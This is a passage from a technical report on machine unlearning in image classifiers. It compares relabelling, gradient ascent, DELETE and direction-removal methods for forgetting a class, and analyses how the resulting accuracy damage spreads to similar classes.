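| 10 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 33 | −0.01 | −0.44 |
| 36 | −0.01 | −0.97 |

Relabelling makes frog the most likely class after three steps. The steps then shrink because $p$ is approaching $q$. Gradient ascent needs 33 steps to change the prediction (to truck), and its steps are largest after the network has stopped predicting automobile. The loss it raises has no maximum, so the automobile logit keeps falling by about 1 per step as long as training continues.

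Two papers on language models, both using cross-entropy loss, reach similar conclusions. *CE-U* (2025) notes that gradient ascent takes small steps early on, while training towards a target that excludes the true answer takes large ones. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on this loss can make a network's weights and gradients grow without bound. A programmer has to decide when to stop gradient ascent, whereas relabelling with a fixed label slows down by itself.

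### Poisoning by the owner

In a label-flipping attack, a form of data poisoning, an outsider changes labels in the training data so that the resulting model makes errors. In poisoned relabelling, the model's owner makes the same kind of change to cause errors on one class. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (Xu, 2024), a survey, has a category called "data influence/poisoning", in which the provider supplies wrong samples of the class to be removed. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the poisoning is a controlled operation by the owner, not an attack. "Relabel with poison" is not a standard name for the method.

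Removing poisoned data is a different task, in which an attack or a mistake has already corrupted the training data and the owner wants to undo the effect on the model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines this task separately from deletion for privacy. According to *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, existing unlearning methods failed at it for several types of attack, on both image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. That failure isn't direct evidence about whether an owner can use wrong labels to make a network forget a class.

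### The output that each kind of label teaches

Relabelling always gives the network a new answer to learn, and the choice of label determines that answer. For an automobile in CIFAR-10, the main options are:

| New label | Output the network learns |
|---|---|
| One random wrong label per image, kept throughout | That label for that image, and an even spread over the wrong classes on average |
| A random wrong label, redrawn every epoch | One ninth for each wrong class |
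| A random label from all ten classes, redrawn every epoch | One tenth for each class, including automobile |
| All nine wrong labels at once | One ninth for each wrong class |
| The nearest wrong class | A confident answer, such as truck |
| One replacement class for the whole forget set | That class, with confidence |

The even spread follows from averaging the loss. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) defines the random label as a uniform draw from the wrong classes. With $K$ classes, the average loss for an image of the forget class $u$ is then

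$$\bar{L} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{r \neq u} \log p_r$$

The slope of the average loss is $p_u$ at the forget class's logit and $p_k - \frac{1}{K-1}$ at every other logit. All the slopes are zero when the forget class has probability 0 and every other class has probability $\frac{1}{K-1}$. The average loss is then at its minimum, which is $\log 9$, or about 2.20, for ten classes.

When the programmer redraws the labels, each training step follows one draw instead of the average. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* relies on such steps being correct on average in its analysis of a two-class model, and *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) averages over the labels in the same way. However, the steps for single images don't shrink to zero. If the network already gives each wrong class a probability of one ninth and the next label is frog, the gradient at the frog logit is −8/9. Later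 labels cancel this push, but the weights keep moving back and forth, so training has a more definite end with a fixed label.

If the programmer draws each label only once, a network could memorise the label of every image, but in a few epochs it is more likely to learn what the images have in common. Two similar photographs of automobiles, one labelled frog and the other ship, push it towards different answers, and the best compromise is to divide its probability evenly among the classes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, found signs of this by measuring entropy, which is high when the probability is evenly divided. After training on random labels, entropy on the forget set was much higher than in the retrained model, which could help an outsider pick out the forgotten images.

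Drawing labels from all the classes weakens the method, because some draws return the true label. The benchmark *Deep Unlearn* (2024) uses this version, which it calls Successive Random Labels, and draws new labels every epoch. The target then gives automobile the same probability as each of the other nine classes, so a small remnant of the original training can make automobile the top prediction. Chang and colleagues also drew from all the classes, and on CIFAR-100 their network still classified 10% of the forget class's training images correctly, ten times the rate expected from guessing.

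Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, remove the randomness from relabelling by using every wrong label. For each image to be forgotten, they put $k-1$ copies into a single batch, where $k$ is the number of classes, and give each copy a different wrong label. One step on this batch follows the exact gradient of the loss averaged over the wrong labels. They designed the method for deletion requests that arrive one at a time, so the computation per request depends on the number of classes, not the size of the dataset.

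They tested it by removing scattered images from a small network trained on MNIST. After 100 removals, accuracy was 99.02% on test images and 99.00% on the removed ones. The retrained and original networks both gave nearly the same figures, so the result doesn't show whether the network forgot the images or didn't change. After 600 removals, test accuracy fell to 96.99%, compared with 99.14% for retraining.

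The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, had a large effect. With Adam, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing at all three learning rates Li and Ghosh tried. Plain gradient descent preserved accuracy only for small numbers of removals, while AdaDelta lost no accuracy after as many as 400. Li and Ghosh attribute this to AdaDelta's robustness, but it may have changed the weights very little. They call the forgetting effect self-explanatory and don't test for it directly.

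### The nearest wrong class

Chen and colleagues object that random labels also shift the boundaries between retained classes at random. Their alternative, Boundary Shrink, gives each forgotten image the label of the wrong class that the original network finds most similar. They chose this because a retrained model assigns forgotten images mostly to particular classes. To find the nearest class, they alter the image $x$ in the direction that raises the loss for its true label $y$:

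$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by the same amount $\epsilon$. The original network then classifies $x'$, and its prediction becomes the new label of the unaltered image $x$. Attackers use the same formula to fool classifiers, with $\epsilon$ small enough that people don't notice the change. Boundary Shrink can use a large $\epsilon$ because the altered image only serves to find a label, so the change doesn't need to be hidden.

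*Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) uses a simpler search that needs no altered image. It picks the wrong class whose predicted probability is closest to that of the true class, which is the runner-up if the image is correctly classified. In the paper's example, relabelling a cat as a car would push the weights in a very different direction from the original label, and the network might forget things it should keep.

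Chen and colleagues compared relabelling with the nearest class to relabelling at random on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network. Accuracy on the retained classes' test images was 83.13% with the nearest class and 81.81% with random labels, against 85.74% for the retrained model. Neither method removed the class completely, and the networks still classified 5.94% and 10.40% of the forget set correctly, respectively. The 10.40% is close to the 10% that would result from drawing random labels from all ten classes, but Chen and colleagues don't specify how they drew them.

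Their other method, Boundary Expanding, relabels every forgotten image as an eleventh class, trains the network, and then deletes the eleventh output. This was about 30 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10, compared with about 5 times for Boundary Shrink, which has to search for labels. But 8.96% of the forget set was still classified correctly. The training signal fades once the eleventh class has nearly all the probability, and at that point the automobile logit may still be higher than the truck logit. If it is, deleting the eleventh output makes automobile the prediction again.

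Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, tested these methods on more datasets and networks. They ran every method below on the forget set alone for 20 epochs, with a separate search for the best learning rate. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs, and Swin-T is a type of transformer. Each cell gives forget accuracy, then retained accuracy, on test images, in percent.

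| Dataset and network | Retrained | Random labels | Nearest class | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 / 95.20 | 1.60 / 82.18 | 4.50 / 84.56 | 7.20 / 75.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0 / 77.64 | 1.00 / 66.99 | 0 / 68.46 | 0 / 70.66 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0 / 64.42 | 2.00 / 58.84 | 2.00 / 57.85 | 2.00 / 56.24 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0 / 92.49 | 0 / 88.16 | 6.80 / 82.79 | 0.20 / 83.77 |
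| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 0 / 82.77 | 0.90 / 70.42 | 2.50 / 58.18 | 0.10 / 71.98 |

Relabelling with the nearest class preserved accuracy on the retained classes slightly better than random labels did in the first two rows, but worse in the other three, by 12 points on Swin-T. The advantage that Chen and colleagues reported is not general. One possible reason is that the model assigns most of the forgotten images to the nearest class, which lowers accuracy on that class.

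Gradient ascent retained more accuracy than random labels in two of the five rows, so a well-chosen learning rate can make up for much of its instability. It still performed worst of the three methods on both measures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

*Not All Wrong Is Bad* extends the search for nearby errors. It finds the smallest alteration that makes the network misclassify a forgotten image, then trains the network on the altered image, labelled with that wrong class, instead of the original. The network already assigns that class to the altered image, so this training does not contradict what it has learned. The method aims to change the decision boundary only near each forgotten image.

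### One replacement class and a pasted patch

The group that zeroed relevant units also developed a more elaborate form of relabelling, which changes the image as well as its label. Chang and colleagues wanted to target the visual evidence for a class, such as a deer's antlers. They work with CIFAR images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and proceed as follows:

1. A separate model ranks concepts by how strongly they indicate each class. For deer the top concept is "antler".
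2. The program picks a replacement class and concept, in this case airplane and "propellers".
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, finds the part of the deer photograph that best matches "antler" and the part of an airplane photograph that best matches "propellers".
4. The program pastes a 64-by-64-pixel patch from the airplane over the antlers and labels the result airplane.
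5. The classifier trains on these images together with the retained ones.

With ResNet-50, the method reduced forget accuracy to zero for deer in CIFAR-10 and for boy in CIFAR-100. Random labels left a forget accuracy of 0.017 for deer and 0.040 for boy on test images. The method's retained accuracy was 0.967 for CIFAR-10 and 0.835 for CIFAR-100, almost the same as with random labels (0.966 and 0.835). The retrained models scored only 0.939 and 0.776, probably because they were trained less thoroughly than the original models, which scored 0.970 and 0.836 on all classes.

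Chang and colleagues then varied the patch and the label separately. The table gives forget accuracy on test images of deer.

| Image used for training | Label airplane | Label deer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered deer | 0.000 | 0.979 |
| Patch over the best match for "antler" | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| Patch at a random position | 0.000 | 0.966 |
| Patch in the centre | 0.132 | 0.945 |
| Airplane image covering the whole deer | 0.925 | 0.551 |

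Relabelling unaltered deer images as airplanes works perfectly without a patch, while adding a patch without changing the label achieves almost nothing. Chang and colleagues therefore identify the consistent replacement label as the main cause of forgetting. The patch can even hinder forgetting. When an airplane covers the whole image, the training example is just an airplane labelled as an airplane, so it does not train the network to change its answer for deer. A smaller patch may cause a similar problem, because the network can predict the new label by recognising the patch. In another experiment, forget accuracy was zero when one, three or five concepts per image were modified, but 0.704 when ten were modified.

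The search for concepts also takes most of the time. The full procedure took 566 seconds for deer, and training accounted for 38.6 of them. On these measures, relabelling every deer as an airplane would have done as well in much less time.

Consistent wrong labels teach the network to predict the replacement class. After the concept-guided method, the network classified 97.4% of deer test images as airplanes, with an average confidence of 0.98. For boy, 77.7% of test images were classified as the replacement class, with a confidence of 0.93. Across three runs, consistent labels quickly brought forget accuracy to zero and kept it there, while random labels left some accuracy or allowed some to return later. However, confidently classifying deer as airplanes is odd behaviour for a network that is supposed never to have seen a deer.

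### Splitting the loss into forgetting and retention

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to compare all these labels. They treat every unlearning method of this kind as training towards a target distribution $q$, and measure the distance to it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This is zero only when the network's output $p$ equals the target. When the target has a single 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so relabelling is a special case.

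The divergence splits into two parts. Let $q^b = (q_u,\,1-q_u)$ hold the target probability of the forget class and the total for all other classes, and define $p^b$ in the same way. Let $\hat q$ and $\hat p$ be the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled so that they add up to 1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q^b\,\|\,p^b) + (1-q_u)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)$$

Zhou and colleagues call the first term the forgetting loss, because it depends only on how much probability the forget class has. The second, the retention loss, depends on how the other classes share the remainder. For a single wrong label $r$, the formula becomes

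$$-\log p_r = -\log(1-p_u) \;-\; \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_u}$$

In the earlier example, automobile had a probability of 0.98, truck 0.015 and frog 0.005. The forgetting loss is $-\log 0.02 = 3.91$ for any wrong label. Truck has three quarters of the remaining probability and frog one quarter, so the retention loss is 0.29 for the label truck and 1.39 for frog. Choosing truck, the nearest class, requires a smaller change to the relative probabilities of the other classes, which is the reasoning behind Boundary Shrink.

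Relabelling trains the classes other than $u$ and $r$ towards a probability of zero, because the slope of the loss at each such class's logit is $p_k$. This target ignores what the original network had learned about which classes resemble each other. It is therefore slightly misleading of Zhou and colleagues to conclude that relabelling provides no supervision for these classes because their terms in the sum vanish when the target is zero.

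Their own method, called DELETE, keeps this information. It removes the forget class from the original network's output for each image and rescales the rest:

$$q_u = 0, \qquad q_k = \frac{p^{\text{orig}}_k}{1-p^{\text{orig}}_u} \quad \text{for } k \neq u$$

In the example, the target is 0.75 for truck and 0.25 for frog, which is the output the original network would give with the forget class's logit masked. DELETE therefore trains the network to reproduce outputs that masking gives without any training, but it changes the weights, so nobody can restore the class by removing a mask. The retention loss starts at zero, so at first only the forgetting loss contributes to the training.

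Using only the forget set, DELETE reached a forget accuracy of zero and a retained accuracy of 95.03% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, against 82.18% for random labels and 95.20% for retraining. On CIFAR-100 it retained 76.57%, almost ten points more than random labels. The two methods trained on the same images with much the same procedure, so the choice of target has a large effect on retained accuracy.

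Zhou and colleagues also tested each part of the target separately. When they left a quarter of the forget class's original probability in it, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images rose from zero to 37.30%, and retained accuracy hardly changed. To test the retention part, they divided the original logits by a number $T$ before computing the target, which makes the probabilities of the other classes more even:

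| $T$ | Forget accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 76.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 30.38 |
| 15 | 0 | 18.81 |

As $T$ grows, the target approaches the even spread that a model learns from random wrong labels. The results support the idea that learning an even spread is damaging, but they probably exaggerate the harm. Training on random labels has an equally flat target and still retained 82.18% in the same paper. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method but don't report a new search for each value of $T$, and a rate that suits a small change of target may be far too high for a large one.

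## How the damage reaches other classes

Zeroing and poisoned relabelling both target one class, but they also affect other classes because the classes share weights and features. For the last layer, a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### One training step and another image

Suppose the programmer trains on an image $x$ with feature vector $h$, predicted probabilities $p$ and new label $q$. With learning rate $\eta$, the output row of class $k$ changes by $\eta\,(q_k - p_k)\,h$. Now take a different image $x'$, with feature vector $h'$. Its logit for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h' + b_k$, so the step changes that logit by

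$$\Delta z_k(x') = \eta\,(q_k - p_k)\,(h \cdot h')$$

The factor $q_k - p_k$ depends only on the image used for training. The dot product $h \cdot h'$ determines how much the other image's outputs change. It is large when both images strongly activate the same features, and zero when they have no active feature in common. If training also changes the constants $b_k$, the dot product becomes $h \cdot h' + 1$, and every image's outputs change at least a little.

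In ResNet-18 and many similar networks, the features that reach the last layer can't be negative, so the dot product of two images' features can't be negative. Training on a cat relabelled as a truck therefore raises the truck logit on nearly every image, including images of frogs and ships. Most of these images are still classified correctly because the rise is too small for the truck logit to overtake that of the correct class.

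### A cat, a dog and a truck

An example network has three features: fur, snout and wheels. Its output rows are (2, 0, 0) for cat, (1, 2, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 2) for truck, and it adds no constants to the outputs. A photograph of a cat has the feature vector (2, 0, 0.5), and a photograph of a dog beside a car has (2, 1.2, 1.5). The programmer wants to remove the class cat, either by zeroing the fur feature or by training for one step on the cat photograph with the label truck, at a learning rate of 0.5.

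| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat image, original logits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat image, fur zeroed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat image, after the relabelling step | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Dog image, original logits | 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Dog image, fur zeroed | 0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Dog image, after the relabelling step | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Both methods succeed on the cat image, but both also make the network classify the dog image as a truck. The relabelling figures come from the formula. The network gave the cat image probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for truck, so $q - p$ is (−0.84, −0.11, 0.96). The dot product of the two feature vectors is $2 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 4.75$. Multiplying $q - p$ by 4.75 and by 0.5 gives changes of −2.0 for cat, −0.3 for dog and +2.3 for truck.

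The two methods produce the same error in different ways. Zeroing lowers the dog logit by 2 and leaves the truck logit unchanged. Relabelling hardly lowers the dog logit but raises the truck logit by 2.3, and most of that rise comes from fur. The new truck row is about (0.96, 0, 2.24), so fur now counts as evidence for a truck.

The outcome also depends on what else is in the picture. A dog with no car behind it, with a feature vector of (2, 1.2, 0), is still classified as a dog under both methods. Its lead over cat grows from 0.4 to 2.4 after zeroing and to 1.9 after relabelling. This is a real benefit of removing a competing class, and the retrained model has it too. Images are at risk when they depend on the forgotten class's features and already have some evidence for another class.

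With random labels, the effect depends on which label is drawn. If we average the step over the two wrong labels, dog and truck, the dog image ends up with logits of 2.0, 5.3 and 4.1 and is still classified as a dog. More generally, random labelling gives every wrong class the same average target. At first the network gives the forget class nearly all the probability, so $p_k$ is close to zero for every other class, and the average step raises their logits about equally without changing their order.

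The average step starts to harm other classes once the forget class has lost its probability. It then lowers the probability of any class that has more than an equal share, which on cat images is usually dog. Because dog images have similar features, training that lowers the dog logit relative to the others on cat images also does so on dog images. The last-layer formula therefore predicts that random labels will mainly hurt the classes most like the forgotten one.

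### When the earlier layers change too

The formula is exact only while the features stay fixed. Relabelling usually trains the whole network, so $h'$ changes along with the output rows. For a small step, the change in the logit is then approximately

$$\Delta z_k(x') \approx \eta \sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,G_{kj}, \qquad G_{kj} = \sum_i \frac{\partial z_k(x')}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial z_j(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

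where $i$ runs over all the weights $\theta_i$ in the network. $G_{kj}$ is large when the weights that raise class $j$'s logit on the training image also raise class $k$'s logit on the other image. If only the output rows change, it equals $h \cdot h'$ for $j = k$ and zero otherwise. In a fully trained network the other entries matter as well, so an error in the cat logit on a cat image can directly lower the dog logit on a dog image.

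In the example, the signal passed back to the earlier layers is the sum of the output rows, each weighted by $q_k - p_k$, which comes to (−1.8, −0.2, 1.9). The earlier layers therefore learn to produce a weaker fur feature and a stronger wheel feature for the cat image. The filters that detect fur on cats also detect it on dogs, so the same change would probably occur for dog images and push them further towards truck.

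### Why the nearest images should lose most

*Forgetting Has Neighbors*, a paper from May 2026, calls this effect localized collateral forgetting, meaning that losses relative to the retrained model are concentrated on images whose features resemble those of the forget set. It proves that such losses occur in simple models with fixed features, then looks for them in real networks.

The result for gradient ascent concerns linear regression, where the model predicts a number and training minimises the squared error. It assumes that the true relationship is linear with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, that the features follow a normal distribution, and that there are more examples than features. The programmer deletes one example $x_f$ by taking $T$ steps of gradient ascent on it. Each step multiplies the model's error on $x_f$ by $g = 1 + 2\eta\,\|x_f\|^2$. For a retained example $x_q$,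 the expected squared error then exceeds that of the retrained model by

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(g^T - 1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. Doubling the dot product quadruples the damage. The fraction is the same for every retained example and grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step enlarges the error on the deleted example by 10%, for instance, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the damage by about 13.

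The result for random labels concerns logistic regression with two classes. At every step, each deleted example gets a new label, and both classes are equally likely, so the label is correct half the time. The model has at least as many features as examples, and no example's feature vector is a combination of the others. The original and retrained models both fit the retained examples exactly, with the same logits. After $T$ steps, the logit of a retained example $x_q$ differs from the retrained model's by

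$$(\Gamma - 1)\,z_0(x_q) + \alpha_q \cdot \bigl(z_T^F - \Gamma z_0^F\bigr)$$

Here $z_0(x_q)$ is the example's original logit, and $z_0^F$ and $z_T^F$ list the logits of the deleted examples before and after unlearning. $\Gamma$ accounts for weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Without weight decay it equals 1 and the first term vanishes. The numbers in $\alpha_q$ are the weights that build the closest possible copy of $x_q$ out of the deleted examples' feature vectors. With a single deleted example, $\alpha_q$ is just

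$$\frac{x_q \cdot x_f}{x_f \cdot x_f}$$

Suppose this ratio is 0.5, there is no weight decay, and random labels lower the deleted example's logit from 6 to 0. The retained example's logit then falls by 3. For the dog and cat images above, the ratio is $4.75 / 4.25$, or 1.12, so the relabelling step moves the dog's logits 12% further than those of the cat it was meant to change. Strong features in a retained image increase the damage, as does high similarity to the deleted image.

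The paper also shows that the model's outputs vary most between runs on the examples closest to the forget set, because the randomness of the labels affects them through $\alpha_q$. If training with weight decay continues indefinitely, every logit tends towards zero on average, so the model favours no class for any image. Training longer on random labels therefore doesn't bring the model closer to the retrained one.

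These results leave out the changes to earlier layers, so they need a test on real networks. The paper tests them by training an MNIST network to forget the digit 9, using only the forget set and either 300 steps of random labels or 120 steps of gradient ascent. Averaged over ten repeats, the remaining digits that were closer to 9 in feature space lost more accuracy relative to a retrained model under both methods. Nine digits are enough to show this trend but too few to establish the theorem's squared relationship.

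### What training on the retained images repairs

Many versions of relabelling also train on retained images with their true labels. For the two-class model, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves that training on the whole retain set can restore the correct logits for every retained training image, if weight decay is negligible and training runs to the end. Logits for new images can still be wrong. If a test image's feature vector combines features of retained and forgotten images, the retrained model's logit includes a contribution from the forgotten part. Random labels set that contribution to zero, and training on the retained images cannot restore it.

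Suppose a test image's feature vector includes half of a forgotten image's feature vector, and zeroing gives the forgotten image a logit of 0 where the retrained model would give it 3. The unlearned model's logit on the test image is then off by 1.5. Accuracy on retained training images can therefore look perfect while predictions on test images near the forget set are still damaged.

The paper's main experiments make a ResNet-56 network unlearn half or 90% of the images in one CIFAR-100 class, couch. The remaining couch images are the nearest neighbours of the forget set. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The random-label method took almost exactly as long as further training on the retain set, so it evidently trained on the retained images too. Gradient ascent used only the forget set.

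| Method | All retained images (half removed) | Retained couches (half removed) | All retained images (90% removed) | Retained couches (90% removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| Further training on the retain set | 94.1 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 94.3 | 68.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 94.8 | 32.4 |

A small average loss can hide a large loss in one class. Using gradient ascent to remove half the couch images lowered performance by 1.3 points across all retained images, but by 33 points on the retained couch images.

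Further training on the retain set is a useful control for random labels because it uses no wrong labels. Both methods lost about 5 or 6 points over all retained images, so the wrong labels can't explain that general loss. It may come from the settings, since the paper accepted overall retained accuracies as low as 90% in exchange for better forgetting. On the retained couches, however, random labels did 7 points worse than the control when half the couches were removed and 24 points worse when 90% were removed. This is good evidence that wrong labels do most of their damage close to the forget set, though the 7-point gap is only about two standard deviations.

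The paper's remedy replaces the random labels with predictions from a small "teacher" network trained on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the forget set. With half the couches removed, this raised accuracy on the retained couches to 97.4%. The paper concludes that random labels cause damage because they conflict with what a retrained model would predict.

In a further test, the teacher learned from 1,000 randomly chosen retained images. It got almost none of the forgotten couches right, whereas the retrained model got 47% right. Its labels therefore imitated the retrained model poorly, yet accuracy on the retained couches was still 97.6%. Something other than the accuracy of the labels must have protected them, perhaps the different optimiser or the steadier targets. The choice of teacher did matter for couches in the test set, where accuracy was 43.0% with the nearby teacher, 37.6%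 with the random one and 49.6% for the retrained model. This matches the theorem, which predicts that training restores accuracy on the retained training images but not on new images like them.

### Accuracy near the forgotten class

When a whole class is forgotten, none of its images remain, so the nearest neighbours belong to other classes. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) propose a measure of damage near the forgotten class that needs no retained images. They alter each image of the forget class in the direction that most confuses the original model, changing no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, which moves the image towards or across the border with another class. The over-unlearning score, OU@$\varepsilon$, is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the unlearned model's output probabilities for the altered images and those of the original model with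 the forget class masked, which DELETE also uses as its target. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

After removing one class from CIFAR-10, they also measured accuracy directly on the retained test images whose features were closest to the average of the forget class. The nearest 2% are 180 images. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18. The figures for the other 90% follow from the overall accuracy and the accuracy on the nearest 10%.

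| Model | All | Nearest 2% | Nearest 10% | Other 90% | OU@0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 57.78 | 77.56 | 95.8 | none |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 81.11 | 84.11 | 95.9 | 0.238 |
| Random labels | 91.41 | 61.67 | 71.33 | 93.6 | 0.156 |
| Nearest-class labels | 87.23 | 54.44 | 66.33 | 89.6 | 0.144 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.37 | 37.78 | 54.89 | 84.3 | 0.327 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 74.44 | 78.78 | 95.7 | 0.122 |

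With random labels, accuracy was 19 points below the retrained model's on the nearest 2% of images, 13 points below on the nearest 10% and only about 2 points below on the rest. The nearest 10% accounted for almost two fifths of the extra errors. Gradient ascent was less selective, lowering accuracy by 29 points on the nearest 10% and nearly 12 points on the rest.

The choice of reference model has an unusually large effect here. The original model scored 57.78% on the nearest 2% of images because it often mistook them for the class that was later removed. The retrained model, which never learned that class, scored 81.11%. Compared with the original model, random labels appear to have improved accuracy on these images by 4 points.

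For the same reason, the over-unlearning score doesn't measure collateral damage as this report defines it. The retrained model scores 0.238, worse than random labels at 0.156, although it has the highest accuracy on every group of images. A model scores better by staying close to the original, and nothing in retraining makes a model match the original's exact probabilities. Ha and colleagues accept this because they aim to preserve the original model's knowledge and don't treat retraining as the standard. The score also ranks nearest-class labels slightly ahead of random labels, even though nearest-class labels did worse on all four accuracy measures. The score separates gradient ascent from the milder methods, but accuracy on nearby images is more informative for finer comparisons.

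### Removing directions instead of units

Zeroing a hidden unit can damage unrelated classes if the unit responds to several unrelated things. Earlier research on language models found neurons that were active in many unrelated contexts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes that such neurons are typical. Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main role if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) reports that a neuron seldom serves two unrelated concepts at the same moment. If most units in image classifiers also have a single main role, zeroing one should mostly harm classes that share its feature, such as dogs and cats if the unit responds to fur.

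A feature may also be spread over many units, in which case zeroing any one of them removes only a part of it. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, remove directions in the space of activations instead. A direction is a fixed combination of units, so zeroing one unit is the special case of a direction that contains only that unit. Their method works on each layer separately:

1. Run a small sample of forget-class images and a small sample of retained images through the network, and record the layer's inputs.
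2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the main directions in each sample.
3. Give each direction a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much of the sample it accounts for. This produces two matrices, $P_f$ for the forget class and $P_r$ for the retained classes.
4. Subtract from the forget-class directions whatever they share with the retained ones, and remove the remainder from the layer's weights.

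In symbols, with $I$ for the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, the directions to remove and the new weights are

$$P_{\text{dis}} = P_f\,(I - P_r), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta\,(I - P_{\text{dis}})^{T}$$

In the cat and dog example, fur is a main direction for cats. If the retained sample includes enough dogs, fur is also one for the retained classes, and the fourth step protects it. If the sample includes no dogs, the method treats fur as specific to cats and removes it. This explanation fits the results Kodge and colleagues got when they removed cat from CIFAR-10 and left one other class out of the retained sample. Dog lost 13.7 points when it was the missing class, while no other class lost more than 1.7.

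They then removed the class Tibetan terrier from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 118 of them dog breeds. For each network, they picked the five classes it most often confused with Tibetan terriers. For one Vision Transformer, these included Shih Tzu and Lhasa Apso. Both networks below had a forget accuracy of zero. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | All classes, before | Retained classes, after | Five most confused classes, before | Five most confused classes, after |
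|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 14.4 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 80.0 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 54.4 |

The five classes lost 49 points in VGG11 and 26 in the Vision Transformer, while the averages fell by about 3 points and 1 point. Four other Vision Transformers lost between 12 and 44 points on their own five most confused classes. These losses are relative to the original model, because retraining on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. A retrained model would probably have done better than the original on the similar breeds, so the damage would be larger if measured against it.

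Two features of the method may have made the losses worse. On ImageNet, the retained sample contained only one image per class, so one photograph represented all Shih Tzus. The program also chose its settings by a score based on average retained accuracy, which barely changes when accuracy falls sharply in five of 999 classes. In the Vision Transformer, the 26-point loss in those five classes lowers the average by only 0.13 points.

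The same calculation shows that the five classes account for only about an eighth of the Vision Transformer's total loss. An average loss of around 9 points across ImageNet's more than one hundred other dog breeds would be enough to explain the rest, even if unrelated classes such as vehicles or furniture lost nothing.

### Losses in unrelated classes

The evidence so far suggests that when random labels remove a single class, classes far from it lose little accuracy. The damage can spread much further when more classes are removed. When Ha and colleagues removed ten classes from CIFAR-100 at once, test accuracy on the retained classes was 17.94% with random labels and 12.62% with gradient ascent, compared with 76.31% for the retrained model. Even if all the accuracy left after random labels came from undamaged classes, it would account for only about 21 of the 90 retained classes. Most classes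 must therefore have lost much of their accuracy, including many that had little in common with the ten removed.

DELETE, which also trains only on the forget set, kept 73.49% when removing ten classes, so this much damage was avoidable. Random labels have also done better on CIFAR-100, keeping 66.99% when Zhou and colleagues used them to remove one class with a carefully chosen learning rate.

Direct measurements for each class are rarer. Shin, Tapia and colleagues (2026) provide some in *ROKA* for gradient ascent on CLIP, which can classify CIFAR-10 images by matching them with the names of the ten classes. They removed one class at a time, tracked the accuracy of all ten, and took the results from the point where the model had nearly forgotten the target class.

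| Class removed | Main losses in other classes | Where images of the worst-hit class went | Class that kept or gained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Frog lost most | Bird | Bird |
| Cat | Dog lost almost 60 points | Horse | Horse |
| Truck | Frog, ship, cat, bird and deer lost 25 to 58 points | Automobile | Automobile |

The result for cat is what one would expect from shared features. The result for truck is almost the reverse. Automobile, the most similar class, kept its accuracy or improved, while four animal classes lost at least 25 points each. Airplane and frog are also an unlikely pair. Intuition about which classes are related is therefore a poor guide to which ones will lose accuracy.

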